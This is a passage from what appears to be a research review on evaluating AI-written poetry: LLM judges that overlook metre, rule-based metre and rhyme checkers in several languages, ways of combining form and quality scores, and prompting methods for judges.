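A judge that misses metre would give the same reward, say 0.8, to four drafts that are equally good except that two scan and two don't. Each draft's weight would then be 1/4 and its signal zero, so the model would learn nothing from them. If the judge gave the two faulty drafts 0.5 instead, the signals would be about +0.46 for the drafts that scan and −0.46 for the others, with τ at 0.3, the value used for the poetry training.

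The three scoring errors therefore affect training differently. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Compressing the gap from 0.3 to 0.03 cuts the signals to about 0.05, so the model learns more slowly. Methods that divide by the spread of the rewards can undo this, unless the rewards have become identical. Selective generosity removes the incentive to repair the overlooked fault. If the repair means losing a striking word that the judge would have rewarded, training will discourage the repair.

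No published experiment seems to have trained a model on the scores of a judge that overlooks metre and then measured the metre of the model's poems. The closest is probably the one by Hernandez and colleagues, which used a word-overlap reward with no term for form. Their model's poetry score rose from 35 to 68 out of 100 according to one LLM judge, and a second judge gave the trained model 59. But nobody measured metre before and after training, so the poems' form could have improved, stayed the same or got worse.

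*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025) used a judge as the reward. The judge gave each text a yes or no, and the trained model reached "excellence rates" between 92.4% and 96.6% on three measures. A model can therefore learn to satisfy a judge very well, but these results don't show what happened to qualities the judge ignored.

There is slightly more evidence about what happens when the reward or selection does include form. In *PoeTone*, Qu, Yuan and Färber (2025) had models write several drafts of a *ci* poem, used a rule-based program to choose the best, and trained three small models on the chosen drafts. The trained models' formal scores improved by up to 5.88%. *LyriCAR* (2025), a method for translating song lyrics, adds a separate reward for rhyme to an LLM judge's score for quality. This suggests that its developers did not trust the judge to reward rhyme by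 itself, but it doesn't measure whether the judge would have done so.

Replacing the LLM judge with a reward model trained on human ratings may help in general. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) found that the best ready-made judge agreed with human preferences between stories 73% of the time, while their trained reward models agreed 78% of the time. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that trained reward models tracked human ratings of comments on stories better than a panel of LLM judges did. But a reward model learns only what its raters rewarded. If its raters were like the annotators who gave full marks to an unrhymed Sonnet 7, it would learn to overlook rhyme too.

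## Can form be checked by program and combined with a judge's score?

If an LLM judge misses broken metre, a program can check form by counting syllables and comparing sounds, while the judge grades imagery and sense. Researchers have written such programs for more than ten languages. It is harder to decide how much a metrical fault should lower the final score.

### How a checker reads an English line

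The checker first looks up each word in a pronouncing dictionary. A common choice is Carnegie Mellon University's, which *From Shijing to English and German* (Jiao and Sun, 2026) uses to find rhymes in English translations of ancient Chinese poems. This dictionary lists a word's sounds and puts a digit after each vowel: 1 for the main stress, 2 for a weaker stress and 0 for none. The entry for "upon" is AH0 P AA1 N, which has two vowels and therefore two syllables, with the stress on the second.

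These entries describe words spoken alone, so they are little help with one-syllable words. "My", for example, can be stressed when spoken alone but rarely is in a line of verse. A simple solution is to accept one-syllable words in any position and test only the longer words.

The checker then compares the line with a template. A strict checker for iambic pentameter might require exactly ten syllables, with the main stress of every longer word in a strong position (S). Here are three lines from Shakespeare's Sonnet 29, with the clearly stressed syllables in capitals:

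| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | W | S | W | S | W | S | W | S | W | S | |
| Line 4 | And | LOOK | u- | PON | my- | SELF | and | CURSE | my | FATE | |
| Line 5 | WISH- | ing | me | LIKE | to | ONE | more | RICH | in | HOPE | |
| Line 3 | And | TROU- | ble | DEAF | HEAV- | en | with | my | BOOT- | less | CRIES |

Line 4 passes. Line 5 fails because "wishing" has its stress in the first position, which should be unstressed. Line 3 fails because it has eleven syllables, which also puts the stresses of "heaven" and "bootless" in positions that should be unstressed. Both rejections are wrong, because poets often reverse the stresses in the first pair of syllables and count "heaven" as one syllable ("heav'n").

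A more useful checker therefore allows a reversed first pair and an extra unstressed syllable at the end, and counts words such as "heaven" as one syllable. All three lines then pass. But a lenient rule also lets bad lines through. "Big dogs ran home but the cat sat in rain" passes even the strict test because all ten words have one syllable, although "the" falls in a strong position and "cat" in a weak one. Using each word's part of speech would help, because articles and prepositions are usually unstressed. Ruiz Fabo, Alonso and colleagues report in *Automatic Metrical Scansion of Poetry in a Low-Resource Setting* that several Spanish scanners do this.

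To test rhyme, the checker compares the sounds from the last stressed vowel to the end of the line. "State" (S T EY1 T) and "fate" (F EY1 T) both end in EY T, so they rhyme. Klumpp (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of Rhyme and Metre in LLM-generated Translations of Poetry*, also requires different consonants before the vowel, so that a word cannot rhyme with itself. Sonnet 29 also pairs "possess'd" with "least", which rhymed for Shakespeare but no longer do, so a checker with a modern dictionary would wrongly mark the pair as a fault.

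### How accurate are the scanners?

The table shows how often scanners get a whole line right. The Spanish and Czech figures come from the review by Ruiz Fabo and colleagues.

| Verse | Scanner | Lines exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Galician, 19th century | Trained ByT5 model | Above 90% |
| Galician, 19th century | Rule-based | 89.9% |
| Spanish sonnets in one metre | Rantanplan | 95% |
| Spanish poems in mixed metres | Rantanplan | 65% |
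| Czech | Older statistical program | 81.9% |
| Czech | Neural network trained on about 59,000 poems | Above 99% |
| Ottoman, modern spelling | Tiryaki's program | 77.6% |
| Ottoman, modern spelling | Older rule-based method | 26.8% |

Two people independently marked the stress patterns of the Galician test lines and agreed on 98.6% of the lines, so the best scanners are still somewhat less reliable than a trained reader. Galician is hard to scan partly because a vowel at the end of one word usually merges with a vowel at the start of the next, which happens in about half of the lines. The rule-based scanner handled rare metrical liberties better than the neural ones, whose training data contained few examples of them.

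Tiryaki's Ottoman scanner works from a spelling that doesn't show long vowels, so it generates up to five scholarly spellings for each word and lists every reading of the line they allow. It then chooses the metre that makes the whole poem most probable, and the best reading of each line under that metre. It identified the correct metre for 99.9% of poems. It scanned 77.6% of lines correctly, or 90.6% when given the scholarly spelling.

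Tiryaki's program also learned how often poets depart from the template. In positions that require a long syllable, 28% of the Turkish syllables were short ones that the reader has to stretch. A checker that allowed no such departures would reject much of the verse in the collection.

Scanning errors also add up over a poem. Suppose a checker rejects one good line in ten, independently of the others. It would find at least one fault in 77% of perfect sonnets (1 − 0.9¹⁴). If it had to accept only ten of the fourteen lines for a sonnet to pass, about 99% of perfect sonnets would pass.

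These figures measure how well a scanner reads lines by real poets, but a grader needs to detect faulty lines. A program that scans most lines correctly can still miss many faults and wrongly flag other lines. Tiryaki comes closest to testing this. He simulated the errors found in web copies and scanned books, and used the program's probabilities to flag lines that fitted the metre badly. In the web copies, it caught 42% of the lines in which an error had changed the syllable pattern, and about half of its flags were correct. In the scanned books, it caught 54%, and two-thirds of its flags were correct.

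Rule-based metre checkers also exist for Telugu and Sanskrit. *METRICALARGS* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2025) recommends them for checking generated poems but doesn't report their accuracy. In the paper's own test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as the judge, approved all eight of GPT-5's Telugu riddles in verse, while the two researchers, both native speakers, approved none. They concluded that the judge relied heavily on meaning, which is why a second check is useful. But a metre checker would not have caught every fault, since the riddle they discuss in detail had a consistent rhythm and failed on grammar and word choice.

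### A program and a judge on the same Czech poems

*Evaluation of Generated Poetry* (Mareček, Motalík Hodková and colleagues, 2025) compares programs with an LLM judge on 100 Czech poems, 20 by human poets and 80 by language models. People, GPT-4o-mini and the programs all marked the poems. The metre program estimates how well each line fits each of four metres, then averages the results for the metre that fits the poem best. RhymeTagger was used for rhyme. The table gives the correlation with a human expert's marks.

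| | Program | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Metre | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Rhyme | 0.48 | 0.21 |

GPT-4o-mini's marks for metre correlated at 0.78 with its own marks for meaning, compared with 0.30 for the human marks. With 100 poems, that gap is far too large to be chance. The model's marks for metre also correlated much better with the human expert's overall impression (0.64) than with the human marks for metre. The model seems to have judged whether the poem made sense, even when prompted only about metre. Each quality had its own prompt, so this can't be the influence of earlier marks in the same reply.

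This is some of the most direct evidence that a judge can score a poem on its meaning instead of its form, though it comes from one small model released in 2024. When asked to analyse each poem step by step, the model identified many features correctly, but most of its labels for metre and rhyme scheme were still wrong.

Mareček and colleagues first counted the stresses that matched the template, much like the strict English checker above, but found that the count did not agree with what people heard as good metre. They replaced it with a program trained on verse that people had annotated.

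On the 20 human poems alone, the rhyme program's correlation with the human marks was −0.04. This is weak evidence against the program because 20 poems is a very small sample. The researchers had also excluded free verse, so most of the poems probably rhymed well and differed little in rhyme quality.

A good form score also barely predicted whether people liked the poem. Overall impression correlated at 0.90 with the human marks for meaning, but only 0.28 with those for rhyme and 0.16 with those for metre. Adding the form program would hardly help predict which poems Czech readers will like, but it would help check whether a poem keeps the requested metre.

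### Shakespeare's sonnets in German

Klumpp used programs to score form and meaning separately in German translations of all 154 of Shakespeare's sonnets. The translations came from five people from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, five LLMs and the translation program DeepL.

For metre, Klumpp finds the changes that turn a line's stresses into the template with the lowest total penalty. Changing a syllable's stress adds 0.2, while adding or removing a syllable adds 0.8 if it is unstressed and 1 if it is stressed. The template's optional eleventh syllable adds 0.4 whether or not the line has it, so a perfect line scores 0.4 rather than zero. The reversed opening of "Wishing me like" would bring its line to 0.8, and a missing unstressed syllable would bring a line to 1.2. The scale therefore penalises a missing or extra syllable more heavily than a misplaced stress.

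The rhyme score is the F1 over pairs of rhyming lines. A Shakespearean sonnet has seven such pairs. A translation that keeps six and adds no others has a precision of 1 and a recall of 6/7, so its F1 is 12/13, or about 0.92.

The meaning score comes from CometKiwi, a relative of COMET that compares a translation with its source and needs no reference translation. These are some of the averages:

| Translation | Meaning (higher is better) | Metre (lower is better) | Rhyme (higher is better) |
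|---|---|---|---|
| Dorothea Tieck, about 1825 | 0.363 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Stefan George, 1909 | 0.320 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| DeepL | 0.614 | 2.86 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5, simple request | 0.568 | 2.26 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, told to keep the form | 0.439 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o, told to keep the form | 0.460 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, after two revisions for form | 0.425 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

DeepL's version has the best meaning score and George's the worst, although DeepL hardly ever rhymes and George was a major poet. The two form scores reverse that order. CometKiwi may give lower scores to the older translations because of their language, and to George's because of its unusual punctuation and lack of capitals, so part of the gap in meaning scores probably doesn't reflect a difference in meaning.

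The form scores miss some faults too. Revising for form improved GPT-4o's metre and rhyme, but the sonnets that Klumpp read closely often contained bad grammar or incomprehensible lines. None of the three measures tests grammar, and a single meaning score for a whole sonnet can hide a line of nonsense. When told to keep the form, GPT-5 rhymed identical syllables, which German readers usually regard as a fault, at least twice in 102 of its 154 translations. A checker without the rule about preceding consonants would have counted these as perfect rhymes.

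### Sending faulty drafts back

A checker can also return a draft to the model that wrote it. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026) built such a loop for Greek in *LLMs Got Rhyme?*. The model writes a short poem with a requested type of rhyme, and a program converts the line endings to sounds and compares them. If a pair fails, the program sends back the reason, for example that the stress falls on the second-last syllable instead of the third-last. The model tries again, up to 15 attempts.

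| Model | Valid poems without the loop | Valid poems with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 3.8% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 42.3% |
| Claude 4.5 | 0% | 34.6% |

There were 26 requests, so Claude 3.7 went from one valid poem to 19. Part of that gain could come from having more attempts. If each draft had a 1 in 26 chance of being valid, 15 independent drafts would include a valid one 44% of the time, even without feedback. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina don't test this. However, in one of their examples, GPT-4o corrected the stress in the next draft after the program pointed out the mistake, so the feedback evidently helped at least sometimes.

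The starting figures were also low partly because the requests were so exact. Some specified whether the consonants before the stressed vowels should match, so a poem could rhyme and still fail. When a request had no such requirement, Claude 3.7 succeeded every time with the loop.

The same program gave the feedback and decided which poems were valid, so a poem that satisfied a mistaken rule would still count as a success. The program also checked only rhyme. Nobody rated the finished poems for sense or beauty, and the German sonnets suggest that both may suffer when a model revises for form.

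### One set of scores, several rankings

Suppose three poets are each asked to write a sonnet. A program scores the form of each poem out of 100, and an LLM judge scores everything else out of 100. Poem A is vivid, but most of its lines don't scan. Poem B is decent in both respects, and Poem C has regular meter but is dull.

| | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form, from the checker | 40 | 80 | 100 | |
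| Quality, from the judge | 90 | 60 | 35 | |
| Average, one-fifth for form | 80 | 64 | 48 | A, B, C |
| Average, half for form | 65 | 70 | 67.5 | B, C, A |
| Form × quality / 100 | 36 | 48 | 35 | B, A, C |
| Form at least 70, then quality | Fails | 60 | 35 | B, C |
| Form at least 90, then quality | Fails | Fails | 35 | C |

Any of the three can win, depending on the rule for combining the scores. An average lets good images make up for broken metre, which is reasonable if the form was only a suggestion. If the request was for a strict sonnet, A should not win, and only a pass condition on form guarantees that.

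Multiplying the scores is a compromise, because a very low value for either one pulls down the product. Mareček and colleagues multiplied their judge's score for meaning by the share of real words in the poem. The product's correlation with overall impression was 0.62, slightly higher than the 0.59 and 0.54 for the two measures separately.

The judge's scoring errors also affect these rules differently. If the judge adds 10 points to every quality score, both averages and both pass conditions keep their order, but the products become 40, 56 and 45, so C overtakes A. Averages can change order when the judge compresses quality scores into a narrow range. If it gives 80 plus a tenth of the quality score, the average with one-fifth for form becomes 79.2 for A, 84.8 for B and 86.8 for C, which reverses the order. The weights in a formula therefore don't show how much each part affects the ranking,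 because a part whose scores hardly vary has little influence even with four-fifths of the weight.

A pass condition avoids that problem but makes the checker's mistakes matter more, because a sonnet just below the threshold fails completely. The threshold should be set by running the checker on good human poems in the same form, since a template as strict as *POEMetric*'s can exclude most of them. A pass condition can also be too strict for training, where a graded form score is more useful until some drafts pass.

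Reporting the two scores separately avoids the need for a rule to combine them. A reader can see that A is the best poem and the worst sonnet, and an editor can choose accordingly. But anyone who has to select one winner still needs a rule, and it's better to choose the rule before seeing the results.

### A weighted score for the *Book of Songs*

Jiao and Sun used a weighted average for translations from the *Shijing*, or *Book of Songs*, the oldest collection of Chinese poetry. Half of the score is accuracy. An expert listed 1,195 difficult expressions in 160 poems, with acceptable translations of each, and a program searches for these near the corresponding line. The other half, called literariness, is the average of three parts:

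- the share of lines that rhyme
- how much of the original's repetition of lines survives
- a mark from Gemini 2.5 Pro for imagery and atmosphere.

Three specialists in the *Shijing* rated seven LLMs' translations of 60 poems. For overall quality in English, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.81 with their ratings, while BERTScore, the best existing metric, reached 0.27. For German, the figures were 0.81 and 0.29.

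Removing one part of the literariness score at a time shows which of them matter. These are the correlations with the specialists' marks for literariness:

| Parts included | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme, repetition and LLM judge | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Rhyme and repetition | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Rhyme and LLM judge | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Repetition and LLM judge | 0.36 | 0.64 |

In English, the LLM judge added only 0.03 to what two simple programs achieved, while the rhyme program made a very large difference. In German, all three parts mattered about equally.

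The specialists' rubric mentioned rhyme at every level. A 4 required most lines to follow a rhyme scheme, and a 1 meant no recognisable structure or rhyme. The program and the specialists were therefore both scoring rhyme, at least in part, which put the competing metrics at a disadvantage because they don't measure it. For this reason, the result does not mean that rhyme is most of what makes an English translation literary. A fairer comparison would have included an LLM judge given the specialists' full rubric, but Jiao and Sun did not test one.

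The score also has some odd rules. A translation gets zero for repetition if the original has no repeated lines, however good the translation is. As printed, the rhyme procedure tests for a pattern such as ABAB only if another line follows, so it would miss that pattern in a poem's last stanza. The mistake may be in the printed version and not in the program. The score doesn't include metre, so its success doesn't show whether a program can grade metre.

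### Keeping metre separate in Arabic

*Shaer* does not combine metre and literary quality into one score. A neural network trained on real poetry identifies the metre of each verse, and the LLM judges score other qualities from 1 to 5. The paper compares its own model, also called Shaer, with the model it was trained from, Yehia-7B, and two other poetry systems. The quality scores below are averages over three judges.

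| Model | Poems in the requested metre | Meaning | Fluency | Coherence | Poeticness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaer | 95.2% | 2.75 | 2.84 | 2.85 | 2.74 |
| Ashaar | 91.3% | 2.24 | 2.51 | 2.37 | 2.26 |
| Fanar-Diwan | 79.6% | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.69 |
| Yehia-7B | 26.5% | 2.91 | 2.98 | 3.09 | 2.65 |

Yehia-7B gets the metre wrong in almost three out of four poems, but it has the best marks for meaning, fluency and coherence. A leaderboard based only on the judges' marks, which don't cover metre, would put it first. A pass condition on metre would put Shaer far ahead, because nearly all of its poems would qualify.

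Three of the researchers also rated five poems from each model without knowing which model had written them. They agreed that Yehia-7B was slightly better on meaning, but preferred Shaer on the other three qualities, scoring it 4.3 to Yehia-7B's 3.3 on poeticness. These were the five poems the LLM judges had ranked highest for each model, so they aren't typical of its output.

Even a metre score needs a rule for combining verses. Suppose the network gives the requested metre a probability of 0.9 in three verses and 0.1 in the fourth. A majority vote passes the poem, and the ordinary average is 0.7. *Shaer* reports the majority vote and the geometric mean, (0.9³ × 0.1)^(1/4), which is about 0.52. The geometric mean penalises a single bad verse more than the ordinary average does.

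The network identifies the right metre for 97.2% of real verses. But it can only label a verse as one of sixteen metres or as prose, so a verse with one misplaced syllable may still be closest to the metre the user requested. The 95.2% is therefore better evidence that Shaer writes in recognisably the right metre than that its verses have no metrical errors.

### Missing letters and fixed lengths

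A program can check some constraints without any knowledge of sound. It can verify a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, by searching for that letter, and it can count words or lines. These checks are exact, apart from decisions such as whether a hyphenated word counts as one or two, so requiring poems to pass them carries little risk of rejecting good work by mistake.

*Shaer* includes a check of this kind, comparing the number of half-lines in each poem with the number requested. The Shaer model produced exactly the right number in 83.4% of poems, and Yehia-7B did so in 44.5%. Shaer's accuracy fell from 98.4% for poems of one to three verses to 29.0% for those of eleven to twenty. The paper also gives partial credit, so a poem with ten half-lines instead of eight scores 0.75. On that measure the gap between the models looks smaller, with Shaer averaging 0.98 and Yehia-7B 0.77.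 Partial credit is sensible when a reader wants a poem of roughly a certain length, but not when the count must be exact.

Bad writing can also pass an exact check. Even a blank page passes a check for avoiding the letter *e*. The Czech models often invented meaningless words, apparently to complete a rhyme, and people marked those poems down heavily. Mareček and colleagues looked up every word in a large dictionary to catch these inventions. The share of real words had a correlation of 0.73 with the human marks for the same quality. A constraint check works best alongside a dictionary check and a judge who reads for sense.

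### Where a form checker fails

A pass condition on metre would reject all free verse, which Mareček and colleagues left out of their tests, as did *Shaer*. Someone therefore has to decide first whether the request calls for a form. A metre-checking program may be unable to make that decision, since Tiryaki's always assigns a poem one of fourteen metres, even when none of them fits.

Deliberate irregularity is harder to handle, because the poem has a metre that the poet breaks for effect. For this reason, the Czech annotators were reluctant to mark poems down for imperfect metre or rhyme. A checker can find the irregular line but can't determine whether it is a mistake. Listing the rejected lines is safer than reporting only a total, because a reader can then overrule the checker.

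Dialect affects rhyme as well as metre. "Dawn" and "morn" rhyme in much of England but not in most of the United States, and the Carnegie Mellon dictionary records American pronunciation. Portuguese has a similar problem. Ruiz Fabo and colleagues mention a scanner designed for the accent of north-eastern Brazil. A checker needs the poet's pronunciation, which may be a historical one for older poets.

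Many languages have no scanner, but building one may take less work than it seems. Ruiz Fabo and colleagues had no annotated Galician verse when they started. They marked 4,287 lines by hand, using their rule-based program for a first draft, and set 800 aside for testing. Their best model has about 300 million parameters, small enough to run on the computers a humanities department usually has.

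## Can the judge itself be made to grade poems better?

A form checker can't grade imagery, so researchers have also tried to improve the LLM judge. Most of their methods change only the prompt, so they are easy to try. But few experiments measured attention to metre, and the largest improvements came from tests in which metre hardly mattered.

### Ranking poems in small batches

A judge that scores one poem at a time can give almost every poem a mark near the middle, but it can't if it has to rank fifteen poems against each other. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues tested ranking in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, using the 90 contemporary poems that lay raters had ranked in nearly the reverse order of quality. They had no expert marks, so they defined quality by place of publication, with *Poetry Magazine* at the top, small magazines in the middle and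 the beginners' forum at the bottom.

In their first experiment, the models read one poem at a time and assigned each to one of the three groups. Claude 3 Opus put 47 of the 90 poems in the middle group, and an older version of GPT-4 put none in the bottom group.

The researchers then gave the judges shuffled batches of 15 poems, five from each group, and told them to score each poem from 1 to 5, use the whole scale, and list the poems from best to worst. Each poem appeared about 17 times over 100 batches. The researchers sorted all 90 poems by their average results and compared the order with the three groups.

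| Rater and method | Correlation with place of publication |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, one poem at a time | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Opus, quality, all 90 poems in one prompt | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Opus, quality, batches of 15, by score | 0.85 |
| Claude 3 Opus, quality, batches of 15, by place in the list | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o, quality, batches of 15, by place in the list | 0.82 |
| Lay raters, quality | −0.33 |
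| Lay raters, novelty (their best criterion) | 0.38 |

Each group has 30 poems, so the correlation in the batch tests is 1 − Σd²/120, where d is how many thirds of the list a poem lands from its own third. A correlation of 0.87 means Σd² is 16, so at least 74 of the 90 poems landed in the right third. At 0.85 it is 18, and one swap between neighbouring thirds could produce that difference. For Claude, therefore, using places in the list instead of scores barely mattered, and nearly all of the gain came with the smaller batches.

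Much of the 0.87 comes from recognising beginners' poems. A judge that spotted all of them but could not tell the two kinds of magazine apart would score about 0.75. The first poem in a batch gets 15 points and the last gets 1. Claude's rankings gave the beginners' poems an average of 3.33, close to the 3 they would get in a perfect ranking. Poems from *Poetry Magazine* averaged 11.65 and those from the small magazines 9.06, and the gap between them is about half what a perfect ranking would show.

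The judge may also have seen who wrote the poems. Under the printed prompt, it has to list filenames in a format that includes the poet's name, and a name known from *Poetry Magazine* would be a strong clue.

Sawicki and colleagues asked Claude in one prompt how unlike other poems each poem was, and in another how similar it was. *Poetry Magazine* ranks first in the published averages for both. Unless the researchers reversed one of the scales without mentioning it, Claude was giving its general impression of quality whatever the question.

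None of this measures attention to metre. Much contemporary magazine poetry is free verse, and the study doesn't report how many of the 90 poems had metre or rhyme. If the beginners rhymed more often than the magazine poets, a judge could have done well by treating rhyme as a fault.

Ranking is a promising remedy for score compression because it forces the judge to distinguish between the poems. It doesn't make the judge consider criteria it has been ignoring, so a judge that ignores metre would still rank fifteen sonnets by their imagery. Like any comparison, ranking also doesn't show how good the poems are overall.

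### Giving the judge the poet's background

*Poller* tried to correct generous marks by having the judge play the poet, though its judges graded interpretations of poems rather than the poems themselves. Five poets supplied 40 unpublished poems in modern Chinese free verse, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote an interpretation of each, covering eight aspects such as imagery, rhythm and emotion. The poets' marks for the correctness of these interpretations averaged 79.08 out of 100, while GPT-4-Turbo's marks for its own interpretations averaged 93.46. The other three judges also marked every aspect higher than the poets did.

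Next, the researchers told each judge to act as the poem's author and gave it 1,000 to 2,500 words on the poet's life, views and critical reception. Another version of the prompt added a sentence telling the judge to state its role before answering. The table shows the gap between each judge's average and the poets' average, averaged over the eight aspects.

| Judge | Basic prompt | Background added | Background added, role stated first |
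|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 14.38 | 10.52 | 6.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.61 | 9.52 | 6.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.01 | 11.88 | 6.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 8.58 | 13.59 | 6.60 |

Biographical background alone helped two judges and made the other two worse. When the judges also had to state their role, all four graded much more like the poets, a surprisingly large effect for one sentence. The researchers didn't test that sentence without the background, so the background may have been unnecessary.

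The gaps are also a poor measure of judgement. A judge that gave every interpretation 79 without reading it would have an average gap of about 1.1, far better than any in the table. The method clearly made the judges less generous, but these figures can't show whether they became better at distinguishing good readings from bad ones.

Rhythm, the aspect closest to form, covered pauses, line breaks and stanzas. GPT-4-Turbo's gap on rhythm shrank from 12.60 to 3.23 with the best prompt, while Qwen's grew from 3.85 to 5.48. A judge of sonnets would probably benefit more from the rules of the form and the liberties poets take with them than from the poet's life story.

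### Sharper rubrics

Adding metre to a rubric that doesn't mention it may not fix the grading, because the judge may not follow the new wording. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers reversed the meaning of the grading criterion for 1,000 health conversations, which should have reversed the judge's verdict. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of the answers written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, because a small model, Mistral 7B, wrote them.

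Clearer rubric wording can also make judges agree more with one another without bringing them closer to people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, apply rubrics to news summaries, medical conversations and chats. A model then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. On the news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the judges rose by 0.069, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. On the medical conversations and chats, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

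Worked examples have a mixed record. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that examples combined with context raised agreement with human raters on essays and on following instructions, while more complex criteria tended to lower it. Lu and colleagues found that one or two creative and uncreative examples did not help their judges of creativity. Even with a list of criteria, the marks stayed bunched in the middle and upper part of the scale.

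Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested several ways of using LLMs to judge 200 short Persian literary texts, many of them a single sentence. Five people rated every text from 1 to 3 on six qualities, and seven LLM judges answered the same questionnaire. The judges' average correlation with the human ratings was about 0.40 for originality but only 0.07 for attractiveness. In pilot tests, showing the judges examples with human marks generally lowered agreement. Having several judges vote or debate worked about as well as using the best single judge.

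Comparing each text with a reference text was less reliable than scoring it alone, and the results depended heavily on the choice of reference. This doesn't contradict the ranking experiment, because no single comparison decides a poem's place in shuffled batches of 15.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's marks changed a lot when Modarres and colleagues paraphrased the question about elaboration (how fully a text develops its idea), and the new marks had a correlation of only 0.36 with the old ones. A simple count of the different content words in each text had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings of elaboration, and did significantly better than Claude on the texts by human writers.

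*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that judges came closest to human raters where a rubric's levels described something visible in the text. A criterion for metre should therefore be more like "at least twelve of the fourteen lines have ten syllables" than "the metre is skilful", which depends on what else the rater has read.

Metre should also have its own prompt. Tutone and colleagues adopted separate prompts after a trial in which scoring 11 qualities in one prompt made the marks rise and fall together. But a separate prompt may not be enough, since GPT-4o-mini had one for metre in the Czech study and its marks still followed meaning.

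### Scansion before scoring

A stricter prompt would make the judge write out each line, divide it into syllables, mark the stresses and compare them with the template before giving a score. For the Sonnet 18 paraphrase, the judge would have to record the extra syllables and misplaced stresses before it could praise the metre. No published study seems to have compared a judge's scores for metre with and without this step.

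There is some indirect evidence. Lu and colleagues found that their judges of creativity improved when they analysed a text's strengths and weaknesses before scoring it. In the closest test involving sound, Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina had models classify Greek rhymes, and step-by-step instructions helped GPT-4o a great deal. That gain was unusual, since in the prompts without retrieved examples, three of the eight models improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. Two of these changes were probably a difference of one answer each.

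A judge that writes out its scansion could misread a few good lines and cite those errors to justify, in convincing detail, a low mark for a perfect sonnet. It makes sense to check the judge's scansions on lines of known metre before letting them affect a score.

A judge may also scan a line correctly and then ignore the result, much as Gemini 3 Pro identified serious mistakes in maths answers but took off too few marks for them. To avoid this, the judge can list the faulty lines and a program can convert their number into a mark by a fixed rule, so the judge no longer decides how many marks to deduct.

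### Marking faults line by line

Listing faulty lines works only if the judge can find them. *JuICE* (2026) tests a similar skill on 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice that LLMs wrote for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Native speakers and two LLMs marked passages with cultural or linguistic errors, including errors of tone and register. The researchers kept only errors that human validators confirmed.

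Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best judge, with an F1 of 0.51. It found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it marked matched a confirmed error. Claude Opus 4.7 marked less. It found 36% of the errors, and 55% of the passages it marked matched a confirmed error. When the researchers counted only errors that people had found in the first round, no judge found more than 48% of them.

When given definitions and examples of every type of error, Gemma 4 reported more real errors but also more false ones. It found 38.5% of the errors instead of 34.0%, but its precision fell from 59.8% to 52.1%, and its F1 rose by only 0.01. When the examples showed only surface errors, such as grammar mistakes and wrong facts, Gemma found fewer errors in four of the five categories that require more interpretation. Examples may therefore narrow the range of errors a judge reports, so a poetry prompt whose examples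 all show missing rhymes might make the judge less likely to report broken metre.

Poems are already divided into lines, so the judge doesn't have to decide where a fault begins and ends. This advantage may be small, because in *JuICE*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 was still just 0.57 when the model only had to decide whether a given sentence contained an error.

Marking line by line works well for faults a reader can count, but it may be worse for judging a whole poem. GPT-4o agreed more closely with human raters of translated poetry when it gave one score than when it listed errors.

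### Four versions of the same poem

The most direct way to test a judge's attention to form is to change metre and meaning independently. Suppose the request is for a sonnet that compares the beloved to summer. Its first line could have these four versions:

| | Right meaning | Wrong meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Metre intact | Shall I compare thee to a summer's day? | Shall I compare thee to a butcher's tray? |
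| Metre broken | Thee shall I compare to a summer's day? | Thee shall I compare to a butcher's tray? |

The broken lines keep their ten syllables and their rhyme, but the stressed "-pare" now falls in a weak position. Their word order is also odd, and a judge might penalise that instead of the metre. "Compare thee shall I to a summer's day?" is a useful control, because its word order is just as odd but it scans.

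A real test would make the same kinds of change throughout a whole poem. Here are invented scores out of ten from a group of experts and two judges:

| Version | Experts | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 9 | 9.6 |
| Metre broken | 5 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Meaning wrong | 4 | 4 | 7.6 |
| Both | 2 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| Average drop for metre | 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Average drop for meaning | 4 | 5 | 1.6 |
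| Metre drop ÷ meaning drop | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

Breaking the metre lowers the experts' score by 9 − 5 = 4 points when the meaning is right and by 4 − 2 = 2 when it is wrong, an average of 3. Getting the meaning wrong lowers it by 9 − 4 = 5 points when the metre is kept and by 5 − 2 = 3 when it is broken, an average of 4.

Judge A matches the experts' scores on two of the four versions but deducts only a sixth as much as they do for broken metre. Judge B scores too high and uses a narrower range of scores, but its deductions for metre and meaning are in the same proportion as the experts'. On the version with only the metre broken, Judge A scores 3.5 points too high and Judge B 3 points too high. Only comparing how far scores drop between versions shows that the judges have different faults.

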